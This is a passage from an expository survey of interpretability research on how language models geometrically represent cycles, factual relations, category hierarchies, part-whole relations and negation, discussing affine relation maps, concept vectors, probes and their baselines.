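cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

To solve the task by rotation, a model would have to multiply two parts of its activations, which no linear map can do. The linear account therefore explains how models represent the days and the relation "one day later", but not the whole calculation.

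### Why circles appear, and how often

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also found circles in word vectors of the word2vec type, so circles don't require a language model. They traced the circles to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December. They proved that if the frequency depends only on this distance, the vectors consist of pairs of sine and cosine waves. The first pair completes one cycle a year and makes the circle, and further pairs complete two cycles, three cycles and so on.

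The full shape therefore needs more than one plane, but "one month later" is still a linear map, which rotates the first plane by 30°, the second by 60° and the third by 90°. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, because many other words also follow the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) applies the same kind of explanation to musical chords and objects in the night sky.

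This account predicts circles wherever text treats a concept as a cycle, but Engels and colleagues found few in the first search. They found the three circles described above among about 500 groups of features in GPT-2, and two among about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B. They could not tell whether such features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or are missed by the method.

Grouping features by cosine similarity probably misses some curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that features covering different parts of a curve need not have similar vectors, so this method can break the curve up. In Llama 3.1 8B, it failed to group the features for days, colours and temperature correctly. Grouping features by which ones are active together worked much better, and also led to a curve for measurement uncertainty in scientific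 text that nobody had been looking for. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used another kind of autoencoder in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

Bhalla and colleagues call curved structures ubiquitous. They chose most of their examples, such as age and temperature, because these concepts vary continuously. Many of the curves have two ends, so they are not circles. Curves appear to be common in these models' activations, but the known circles still come mainly from the calendar, the colour wheel and numbers.

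## What happens when many items share the same answer?

Each weekday has its own successor, so a rotation can map the seven days to seven different answers. The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, however, must both map to France. A constant offset cannot map two different vectors to the same one, but an affine map can, because its matrix can discard whatever distinguishes one French landmark from another.

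Suppose the first number of a landmark's activation depends on its country and the second on which landmark it is. The Eiffel Tower is at (1, 3), the Louvre at (1, −2), the Colosseum at (−1, 4) and the Trevi Fountain at (−1, 1). France is at (2, 5) and Italy at (2, 1). The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), followed by the vector (2, 3), gives the map

(x, y) → (2, 2x + 3)

This takes both French landmarks to (2, 5) and both Italian ones to (2, 1). The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre differ by (0, 5), which the matrix turns into (0, 0).

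The map works only because the two countries' landmarks are already separated in the activations. An affine map sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. If an Italian landmark were exactly halfway between the two French landmarks, any affine map that sent both French landmarks to France would send the Italian one there too.

### Deriving a map from the model itself

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J. When the model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it has an activation s for the subject, Miles Davis, at an early or middle layer. Later layers turn this into the final activation at the end of the prompt, F(s), which gives "trumpet" the highest score. F is a complicated function, but close to any one subject s₀ it is nearly affine:

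F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes. Multiplying out gives Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. Hernandez and colleagues compute W and b for eight example subjects, average them, and call the result a linear relational embedding.

The averaged matrix points the output in roughly the right direction but doesn't move it far enough. For four relations, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as fast between one subject and another as W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply W by a number β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J:

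predicted output = βWs + b

They then apply the map to new subjects and check how often its highest-scoring word matches the model's top prediction. This share, the map's faithfulness, measures how well the map reproduces the model's predictions, whether or not they are correct, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J gets right.

When β is 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, and its faithfulness averages 17% across relations. The average rises to 43% when β is 1 and to 59% when β is 2.25. So most of the map's faithfulness depends on the subject, which affects the output only through the matrix.

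The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was 98% for comparatives such as "bigger", 88% for capitals and 36% for the country of a landmark. It was only 7% for a person's father and 6% for a company's chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues also tried a constant offset, the average difference between output and subject, which was less faithful than the affine map in every category of relation.

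The opposite simplification keeps the matrix and drops the added vector. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that this does nearly as well as the full affine map for word forms, where faithfulness reaches about 90%. Word-form relations also came closest to constant offsets in word vectors.

Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards to test whether the model uses the information that the map extracts. They looked for a change to the activation for Miles Davis that would make GPT-J answer "guitar". A matrix that discards information has no exact inverse, so they used an approximate one built from the matrix's strongest directions. In the landmark example, the approximate inverse gives a change of (−2, 0), which moves the Eiffel Tower to (−1, 3). This puts it in Italy but leaves the number that identifies it unchanged. Edits made with the approximate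 inverse succeeded 81% of the time on average, and 31% of the time even for chief executives.

### One map for many relations

A matrix that keeps only the country should work on anything that has a country, not just on landmarks. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The dataset has three relations about gender stereotypes, for occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics. The maps for these three relations were interchangeable, scoring around 65% in any combination. The occupations map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did.

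Christ and colleagues then built a larger set of 79 relations, many of which overlap in meaning. The maps formed groups that worked on each other's subjects, including one for countries and one for opposites. They conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as "country of X", from many types of subject. But some of the overlap has little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" often begin with the same token. Another group of maps copies part of the subject, such as the mathematician's name from the name of a theorem.

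The maps are also very redundant. Storing 47 matrices for GPT-J separately takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with one small network, which compresses the subject's activation, combines it with a vector for the relation and expands the result into an answer. The network uses under a million numbers and scored higher than the original maps, which averaged 41%.

This comparison favours the small network, because Christ and colleagues trained it on the correct answers, while each original map came from eight examples. They also count a success only if the map gives the correct answer, so their scores do not measure faithfulness in the original sense. On subjects left out of training, the network averaged 42% across the 79 relations, compared with 30% for always giving a relation's most common answer. It scored 96% on unseen arithmetic relations such as "plus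 6", but otherwise it could produce a working map for a new relation only if the training set included a very similar relation.

If maps extract only broad properties, it is unclear how they could distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. An experiment by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggests that the distinction comes largely from the added vector. They used 22 countries, such as Canada, whose capital is not their largest city. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, the map for capitals gave the correct answer for 12 of the 22 countries. It still gave 12 correct answers when they replaced its matrix with the one from the map for largest cities, but the added vector alone gave none. Putting the capital map's matrix into the map for largest cities reduced that map's correct answers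 from 12 to 8.

In these maps, a constant vector helps select the relation, and the matrix adds what the model associates with the country. The vector is the same for every country, like a constant offset, but it produces an answer only when combined with the matrix.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some relations fit an affine map much better than others. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father, although the capital figure comes from fewer than ten test countries. They suspected that the difference depends mostly on what the subject's activation contains before anyone asks a question.

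To test this, they built a readout called the entity lens. For a country, it works as follows:

1. Put several other countries into the prompt "{} is known for" and compute the Jacobian for each.
2. Subtract each of these countries' activations from that of the country in question.
3. Multiply each difference by the matching Jacobian and average the results.
4. Score every word in the vocabulary with this average, and note the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about the relation.

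The lens uses no question about capitals and no examples of them, yet relations whose answers ranked high in the lens tended to have faithful maps. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means identical orderings. In six other models, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In three of those six models, a simpler readout that scores words directly from the subject's activation predicted faithfulness better, clearly in Qwen3 8B (0.79 against 0.66) but only slightly in GPT-J and Mistral 7B.

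The subtraction in the second step works poorly when many subjects share an answer, because it removes much of what they have in common. Rohweder and colleagues tested the lens on the native language of 61 French speakers. The word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the people used for comparison spoke other languages, but 665 when they also spoke French. A version without the subtraction avoids this problem and predicts faithfulness about as well, with a correlation of 0.77.

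Rohweder and colleagues think that an affine map works when the model readily associates the subject with the answer. To test this, they had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the answer came up. A city's country appeared 96% of the time and a person's father 11%, which fits the explanation. But capitals appeared only 29% of the time and a star's constellation 48%, although the map is far more faithful for capitals than for constellations. So the model's tendency to mention capitals is not the only reason the map works well for them.

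How often the subject and the answer appear together in the training text also matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a good map is very likely to exist once this frequency passes a threshold, even early in training. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, the frequency correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, lower than the lens did.

### Why fathers are harder than continents

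The table combines Hernandez and colleagues' results for GPT-J with Rohweder and colleagues' results for OLMo-3-7B on the same dataset.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Different answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to continent | 189 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| Person to instrument | 86 | 6 | 59% | 89% |
| Star to constellation | 12 | 31 | 41% | 47% |
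| Landmark to country | 9 | 91 | 36% | 80% |
| Country to capital | 1 | 24 | 88% | 87.5% |
| Company to chief executive | 1 | 287 | 6% | 5% |
| Person to father | 1 | 968 | 7% | 7.5% |

In both models, the affine map is much more faithful for continents than for fathers. The algebra of constant offsets would lead us to expect a quite different result, because it excludes the first four relations and allows the last three, if we leave out siblings.

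A relation is easier for an affine map when many items share an answer, because the map has fewer distinctions to preserve. The points for five continents span at most four dimensions, so a matrix that sorts landmarks by continent can discard all but four directions. A map from people to 968 fathers has to keep far more detail about each person.

But sharing is only part of the explanation. Across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the number of subjects per answer correlated with faithfulness at only 0.36, which could be due to chance. Capitals, which have one subject each, do about as well as continents in OLMo and much better in GPT-J. The OLMo scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored.

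The effect of the number of subjects per answer is clearer in the entity lens's prediction errors. For continents, which many landmarks share, the map was 24 percentage points more faithful than the lens predicted. With only a few continents to choose from, the map can rank "Europe" first without a strong association between it and the landmark. For fathers, mothers and chief executives, the map was 26 to 38 points less faithful than predicted. With hundreds of names to choose from, a moderately strong association is not enough to rank the right one first.

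A relation with many answers can still have an affine map. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on random facts from up to 16 relations, each pairing 4,096 subjects one-to-one with 4,096 answers. Models with only 128 numbers per vector learned every fact. A separate linear map for each relation could then read nearly all the answers from the subjects' vectors, even for subjects not used to fit the map.

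This is possible because the right answer only has to score higher than the others, so the answers don't each need their own dimension. A space of 128 dimensions has room for thousands of vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Each subject's vector was approximately a sum of codes, one for each of its answers. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects.

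A large language model could therefore store fathers in a form that an affine map can read, but the models tested so far apparently do not. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many names to encode at a single layer, and that GPT-J retrieves them in several steps. GPT-J has learned many of the answers, since it correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies. The task was also easier for the small transformers, because their vectors only had to encode the facts.

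### Knowledge or guessing?

When there are few possible answers, a map can agree with the model while using little information about the subject. In the extreme case, where a model gives every subject the same answer, a map with all its weights at zero reproduces the model perfectly. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) point out this extreme case in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* and propose a score that detects when a model's answers hardly vary, so that researchers can discount such results.

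Similarly, OLMo-3-7B begins its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people when the relation is from a person to their university. Faithfulness counts only the first token of an answer, so a map that always produced "University" would match the model about 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness Rohweder and colleagues report. They first measured 100% faithfulness for the years in which US presidents were born or elected, because the map and the model were both producing the space before the number. After they corrected this, the scores were 74% and 79%.

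On average, however, the maps do much better than a constant guess. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, measured faithfulness of 53% to 56% in four models, against about 20% for always giving the most common answer. A map can also beat a constant guess on individual relations with few answers. The dataset has only five sports, and Rohweder and colleagues' full map gave the right one for 22 of 24 athletes. The added vector alone was right for 6, and combining it with the lens readout for a different subject was right for 3. The map must therefore use information about the athlete.

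Hernandez and colleagues found further evidence of stored knowledge by using prompts designed to mislead GPT-J. One type of prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", then repeated the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer to only 2% of these prompts. But when they applied the relation's map to the activation for the subject, "England" in this example, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

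Information about the subject may still only hint at the answer. In OLMo-3-7B, the map from a person's name to their religion is 97% faithful, although a name doesn't determine anyone's religion. The map reproduces the model's stereotype, and faithfulness alone can't distinguish a stereotype from knowledge.

Lu and colleagues tested guessing directly by asking four models about 3,000 made-up people, places and things. Asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered "United States". The better an affine map fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across 15 relations. They suggest that a model can use the general pattern of a relation that an affine map fits well to produce a plausible answer for any subject, known or not. An affine map also has an output for every input.

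The number of possible answers may explain part of this result. The correlation was no longer statistically significant when Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of answers, though it remained significant under five similar controls. Most of the models almost stopped inventing answers when the prompt instructed them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. For real subjects, a better fit was associated with a higher share of correct answers among those the models gave. A relation that fits an affine map well therefore seems to make both recall and plausible guessing easier, and a high faithfulness score doesn't show which of the two produced a particular answer.

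## How do language models represent kinds and parts?

A matrix that maps cities to their countries only has to discard what distinguishes cities in the same country. Kinds are harder because they nest. The difference between dogs and cats has to disappear at "mammal", and the difference between mammals and birds at "animal". No constant offset can do this, because "is a kind of" is transitive and many kinds share a parent. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a geometry in which each category has its own vector and a more specific category adds a component at right angles to it.

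### A vector for each category

The proposal concerns a model's last step, in which it scores possible next words. Adding a vector v to the final activation raises the score of a word with output vector γ by v · γ. If v represents "animal", Park and colleagues require that adding it make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words. If "dog" gained more than "cat", v would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". So v must have the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with the output vectors of all other words is zero.

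The right angles follow from the same requirement. Adding the animal vector must not favour mammals over other animals, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the vector that distinguishes mammals from other animals, which is the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Park and colleagues also proved that successive steps down the hierarchy are perpendicular to each other.

To raise the probability of any one of three sibling categories, such as dog, cat and horse, without changing the odds between the other two, a model has to represent them as the corners of a triangle. If they were on one line with cat in the middle, moving an activation towards horse would also raise the odds of cat over dog. Four siblings form a tetrahedron, and k siblings form a simplex, which has k corners in k − 1 dimensions.

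A small example satisfies these conditions:

| Category | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Mammal | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 1, 1, 0) |
| Cat | (2, 1, 0, 1) |

Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. The step from dog to mammal is (0, 0, −1, 0), the step from cat to mammal is (0, 0, 0, −1), and the step from mammal to animal is (0, −1, 0, 0). These three steps are at right angles to each other, so they don't share a direction. The best constant offset from dog and cat to mammal is (0, 0, −0.5, −0.5), which misses mammal by 0.71, compared with 1 for no offset. If mammal had ten children arranged this way, the best offset would miss by 0.95.

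A matrix can make these steps. Setting the last two numbers to zero takes both dog and cat to mammal, and setting the second number to zero as well takes them to animal. The animal vector has a dot product of 4 with mammal, dog and cat, so it can be used to detect animals or steer towards them, even though no constant offset takes all three to animal.

### Testing the picture on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this account on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using categories from WordNet. For Gemma, they kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They whitened the output vectors, shifting and stretching them so that they vary equally in every direction. For each category, they then looked for a vector that has nearly the same dot product with every word in the category and separates those words from others.

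The researchers fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So the vectors capture something that a category's words have in common.

They also calculated the effect of adding a vector that points from "plant" to "animal". On average, it made animal words about 170 times as likely relative to plant words and hardly changed the balance between mammal and reptile words. But the effect varied between individual mammal–reptile pairs, and a shift of one standard deviation would make one word over three times as likely relative to the other. These figures come from dot products between the vector and words that helped determine it, so they don't show how adding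 the vector would change what the model writes.

The right angles also depend on the whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's output vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parents and differences were no longer close to zero. They note that their method for choosing the measure works only for the final layer.

### Would random vectors look the same?

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma 2B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this and whitening together explain both the right angles and the simplices. Whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles with one another. If there were no more words than dimensions, it could make them exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would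 then pass the test.

The critics ran Park and colleagues' code on categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals, and so did plots made with random, untrained output vectors. Joy and sadness also appeared perpendicular, although the critics expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

A meaningless hierarchy can pass a test of whether the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. Suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each category is represented by the average of its words. If the child contains the first two words and the parent contains all four, the child is at (½, ½, 0, 0) and the parent is at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The difference, (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), is exactly perpendicular to the parent whatever the words mean, because the child's words are counted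 again in the parent.

Kiho Park replied to an earlier version of the criticism, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, and agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines. The revised paper includes three baselines.

The researchers first replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) moved far from zero. We would expect this of unrelated vectors. For example, if the parent is (1, 0) and the child is (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't bring the cosine near zero for a random pair.

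Next they shuffled the output vectors among the words but kept each child category's words inside its parent's. The right angles remained, as in the four-word example. So they estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, which meant that a child's sample no longer lay wholly inside its parent's. The cosine then moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

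The real vectors pass this last test because the words in a category share a component, so different samples give similar results. The angle itself is less informative, because in 2,048 dimensions whatever a child adds to its parent's component will probably be almost perpendicular to it. The similarity between siblings is better evidence of a hierarchy. In Gemma, the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" are similar, as they should be if both contain the component for "animal", and shuffling removes the similarity.

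Park also redid the calculation for joy and sadness. The cosine between their vectors was 0.22, and the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, so the pair doesn't pass the test for parent and child. The theory also doesn't require opposites to have opposite vectors. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so their vectors should share an emotion component.

### A hierarchy from word counts

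Even if the geometry reflects meaning, a model might acquire it without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other, much as Karkada and colleagues did for the circle of months. They found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear together more often, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

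Flower and tree are kinds of plant, and bird and fish are kinds of animal. Word2vec makes the dot product of two words' vectors roughly match how much more often the words appear together than chance would predict. Suppose the dot product is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two words in the same branch, and 0.2 for words in different branches. We can measure how strongly the vectors separate plants from animals by adding one word's dot products within its branch, including with itself, and subtracting its dot products with the other branch, which gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The separation between flower and tree is flower's dot product with itself minus its dot product with tree, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The plant–animal separation is stronger because words in the same branch appear together more often than words in different branches.

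Nava and Wyart proved a general version for balanced trees in which every category has two children. The directions with the most variation separate the largest branches, and directions with less variation separate progressively smaller ones. In word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, the leading directions matched this prediction much better than after shuffling, with or without whitening.

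Nava and Wyart also built vectors using only the fitted curve and no language model, then repeated Park and colleagues' test. Even without noise, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent's vector. The observed geometry could therefore arise without exactly orthogonal concept directions, and without the requirement that a push towards "animal" leave the relative odds of different animals unchanged. A model could still use the geometry, whatever its origin. The theory does not cover how a transformer learns or how it handles words with several meanings, which they left out.

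### Beyond the final layer

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for the same pattern in 44 models, 19 for language and 25 for images. They represented each concept by an average over its members. The cosine between a child and its parent was about 0.72, and the cosine between the parent and the difference between the two was about 0. The pattern held at every layer.

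If the difference is perpendicular to the parent, these two numbers imply that the parent is 0.72 times as long as the child and the difference is 0.69 times as long. So the part of the dog vector that distinguishes dogs from other mammals is about as long as the part they share.

The arrows from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of −0.30, so siblings tend to lie on different sides of their parent. The steps from the children back to the parent therefore point partly against each other, which fits a constant offset even less well than the right angles in the small example. However, averaging can also produce a negative cosine. If a parent is the average of four children that are all equally far from it, the arrows sum to zero and their average cosine is −0.33. And if a parent's average includes its children's members, the right angle may also come partly from counting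 those members in both averages.

Offsets between concepts are much more consistent from one model to another. After Shang and colleagues rotated one language model's space to match another's, offsets between two concepts, such as the one from cat to dog, had an average cosine of 0.91 with their counterparts in the other model. The offset from cat to dog can be similar in two models even if neither model has a common offset from child to parent.

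Park and colleagues' method also requires each concept to be a single token, which excludes facts such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to multi-token names and to the intermediate layers. According to Nava and Wyart, it found that linear maps can predict the activation of a general concept from that of a more specific one. That fits the small example, where moving up a level requires a matrix that removes detail.

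### Kinds as overlapping regions

Kinds can also be represented by their attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats each attribute, such as "has feathers", as a direction with a threshold. The points above the threshold fill half of the space. A concept with several attributes is the region where those halves overlap, so adding an attribute can only make the region smaller.

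Suppose each thing is a point in a plane, with a positive first coordinate if it has feathers and a positive second coordinate if it hunts. Feathered things occupy the right half of the plane, and feathered hunters occupy the upper right quarter. The quarter lies inside the half, so every feathered hunter is feathered.

Real activations don't separate so cleanly, so Xiong measures inclusion by degree. The method projects a concept's activation onto each attribute direction and scales the resulting list of numbers to length 1. For concepts A and B with lists a and b, the score is

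inclusion of A in B = Σ φ(bₘ) σ(aₘ) / Σ φ(bₘ)

The sums run over the attributes m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns A's number into a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B.

Suppose "feathered" has the list (1, 0), "hunter" has (0, 1), and "feathered hunter" has (0.71, 0.71). The score for including feathered hunters in feathered things is 0.67, which is correctly higher than the score for the reverse, but only slightly (0.62). Unlike containment between real regions, the score is also not transitive. With a cut-off of 0.6, feathered things count as feathered hunters (0.62) and feathered hunters count as hunters (0.67), but feathered things do not count as hunters (0.58).

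Xiong tested the method on animals, plants, food, events and cognition in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose the attributes and label which concepts had them. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. For attributes, a direction and threshold had an F1 of 70% to 83%, against 45% to 50% for random directions. For "is a kind of", predictions from the inclusion score had an F1 of 57% to 77%, against 33% to 51% at random.

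The inclusion score usually did better than a simpler baseline based on averages, but on plants in Mistral 7B the baseline scored 60.5% and the inclusion score 57.1%. The evidence is therefore stronger for attributes that a linear probe can read than for a full system of nested regions.

### Can a probe recognize six relations?

So far the evidence has come mostly from categories. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They tested whether the activations of two nouns, taken from separate sentences, can be used to tell how the nouns are related. The six relations they tested were more general kind, more specific kind, whole, part, synonym and antonym.

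For each relation r, their probe learns a matrix W and gives a pair of activations w and v the score

score = wᵀ W v

This is called a bilinear probe. Multiplying W by the first activation gives the weights of a linear probe on the second, so each word can have its own boundary between related and unrelated words, which a constant offset does not allow. The probe can also represent both one-way and two-way relations. With the matrix whose rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 1, and swapping the two gives −1. With a symmetric matrix, the order does not affect the score. The proofs against constant offsets therefore cannot explain why a bilinear probe fails.

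Probes can succeed by memorizing words. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older Google model, in which a probe for "is a kind of" was over 90% accurate if it had met the more specific word in training, and below 60% if both words were new. They took several precautions:

- No word appeared in both training and test pairs, even in another form such as "bodies" for "body".
- The two words of a pair never came from the same sentence.
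- The training pairs never included the same pair of meanings in both orders, and for kinds they included only direct links.
- A second probe learned from random vectors, and Cao and colleagues subtracted its score from the real one.

The words came from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the meaning of each noun. The dataset had about 2.7 million pairs of word occurrences, including 500,000 unrelated pairs. The table shows F1 scores after subtraction, using final-layer activations. FastText is a set of fixed word vectors, ModernBERT is a small model that fills in missing words, and LLaDA generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds.

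| Second word is | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general (robin → bird) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| More specific (bird → robin) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| The whole (leg → body) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| A part (body → leg) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| A synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| An antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
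| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The best scores for kinds and parts are between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.12 for synonyms and 0.16 for antonyms. The best result for antonyms comes from fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. Cao and colleagues suggest that antonymy depends heavily on the particular words, which fixed vectors hold a lot of information about.

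Diera and Scherp's probe, in contrast, recognized 98% of antonym pairs in the same Llama model. But they put both words into one sentence, so the model could compute the relation as it processed the sentence. Cao and colleagues' probe had to find the relation in two activations computed separately. Cao and colleagues also had only 137 semantic antonym pairs, compared with more than 3,500 pairs for each direction of "is a kind of". The two results suggest that Llama can compute a relation between words that it doesn't represent clearly in the position of each word.

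To test symmetry, Cao and colleagues swapped the words in each pair. If the probe labels robin → bird "more general", it should label bird → robin "more specific", but it should still label synonyms as synonyms. The score is the share of pairs the probe labels correctly in both orders, again minus the result for random vectors. Llama scored 0.18 and 0.17 for the two directions of kinds, 0.07 for both directions of parts, 0.05 for antonyms and 0.02 for synonyms. These scores are low partly because the probe often mislabels pairs even when tested on only one order.

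The transitivity test used a probe trained on direct links such as robin → bird and applied it to indirect ones such as robin → animal, with two to nine steps between the words. Llama's average score was 0.15 for finding the more general kind and 0.12 for the more specific one. Its score stayed above 0.10 up to six steps but fell below zero at nine. ModernBERT averaged 0.11 and 0.06, in the same order, and the averages for LLaDA and fastText were negative.

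Even if a model's activations fit Park and colleagues' geometry exactly, distant links could be harder to detect. In the small example, dog has a dot product of 5 with mammal but only 4 with animal, because more general categories have shorter vectors. Dog and cat also have a dot product of 5, so the dot product alone would not distinguish a parent from a sibling.

Cao and colleagues also removed information from the activations, either by hiding the word itself or by disrupting the attention that brings in its context. On the "more general" relation, hiding the word lowered Llama's score by 0.17 on average, and disrupting the context lowered it by 0.06. ModernBERT's score fell by 0.11 and 0.15, respectively. Much of the information the probe detects in Llama therefore comes from the word itself.

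### Why parts have no common direction

A car has wheels and an engine, and bicycles and lorries also have wheels. A constant offset cannot represent the relation between part and whole, because it would link each whole to only one part and each part to only one whole. The offsets from wholes to their parts could still point in roughly the same direction. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, looked for such a direction in the input and output vectors of Llama 2 7B.

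According to Cao and colleagues, Proietti and Lenci tested for a part–whole direction using about 1,000 pairs of parts and wholes, plus pairs that did not stand in this relation. Such a direction should have a large dot product with the difference between a part and its whole, and a small one with the differences within the other pairs. Proietti and Lenci found a suitable direction only within particular classes, such as vehicles or mammals, and conclude that the model groups the parts of one class together but has no general representation of "is part of".

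A direction found within one class may also be weaker evidence of a part-whole relation than it seems. The offsets between vehicle parts and vehicles may be nearly parallel only because the parts occupy one region and the vehicles another, as with countries and capitals in word vectors.

The word "part" covers several relations, which may be another reason no single direction fits. Proietti and Lenci give the examples of a handle and a cup, a tree and a forest, a slice and a pie, and gin and a martini. Mixing these types can break transitivity, since a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but people don't normally consider a branch part of a forest.

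All these types share the property that if a wing is part of a bird, the bird is not part of the wing. Proietti and Lenci also tested this property by asking models questions and by comparing the probabilities of sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" with those of their reversed versions. The models did not reliably capture this property in general, and those trained to follow instructions were much better at listing an object's parts than at answering questions about the relation. Cao and colleagues' probe had a similar weakness in Llama. It identified wholes about as well as more general kinds, but was much less likely to classify a part-whole pair correctly in both orders.

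## Can one direction carry negation, and do truth probes survive it?

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) made six language models insert "not" into their translations by adding a single vector to the models' activations, even though negation seems to face the same obstacle as opposites. Negating "the door is open" gives "the door is not open", and negating that brings back the original meaning. A constant offset that did this for every sentence would have to be zero.

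This is possible because a sentence's polarity is different from the act of negating it. Polarity is whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and a direction can represent a property with two values. Negating switches a sentence from either polarity to the other. If every pair runs from an affirmative sentence to its negated version, the pairs form separate chains, as they did for likely → unlikely, and a constant offset is possible, but it is not possible once the pairs run both ways.

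### Inserting and removing "not"

Nguyen and colleagues generated 350 pairs of sentences in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They gave the models the sentences to translate and used 150 pairs per language to compute a steering vector, the average difference from affirmative to negated sentences. Then, at one layer, they added a multiple of this vector to the activation of every token in a new sentence.

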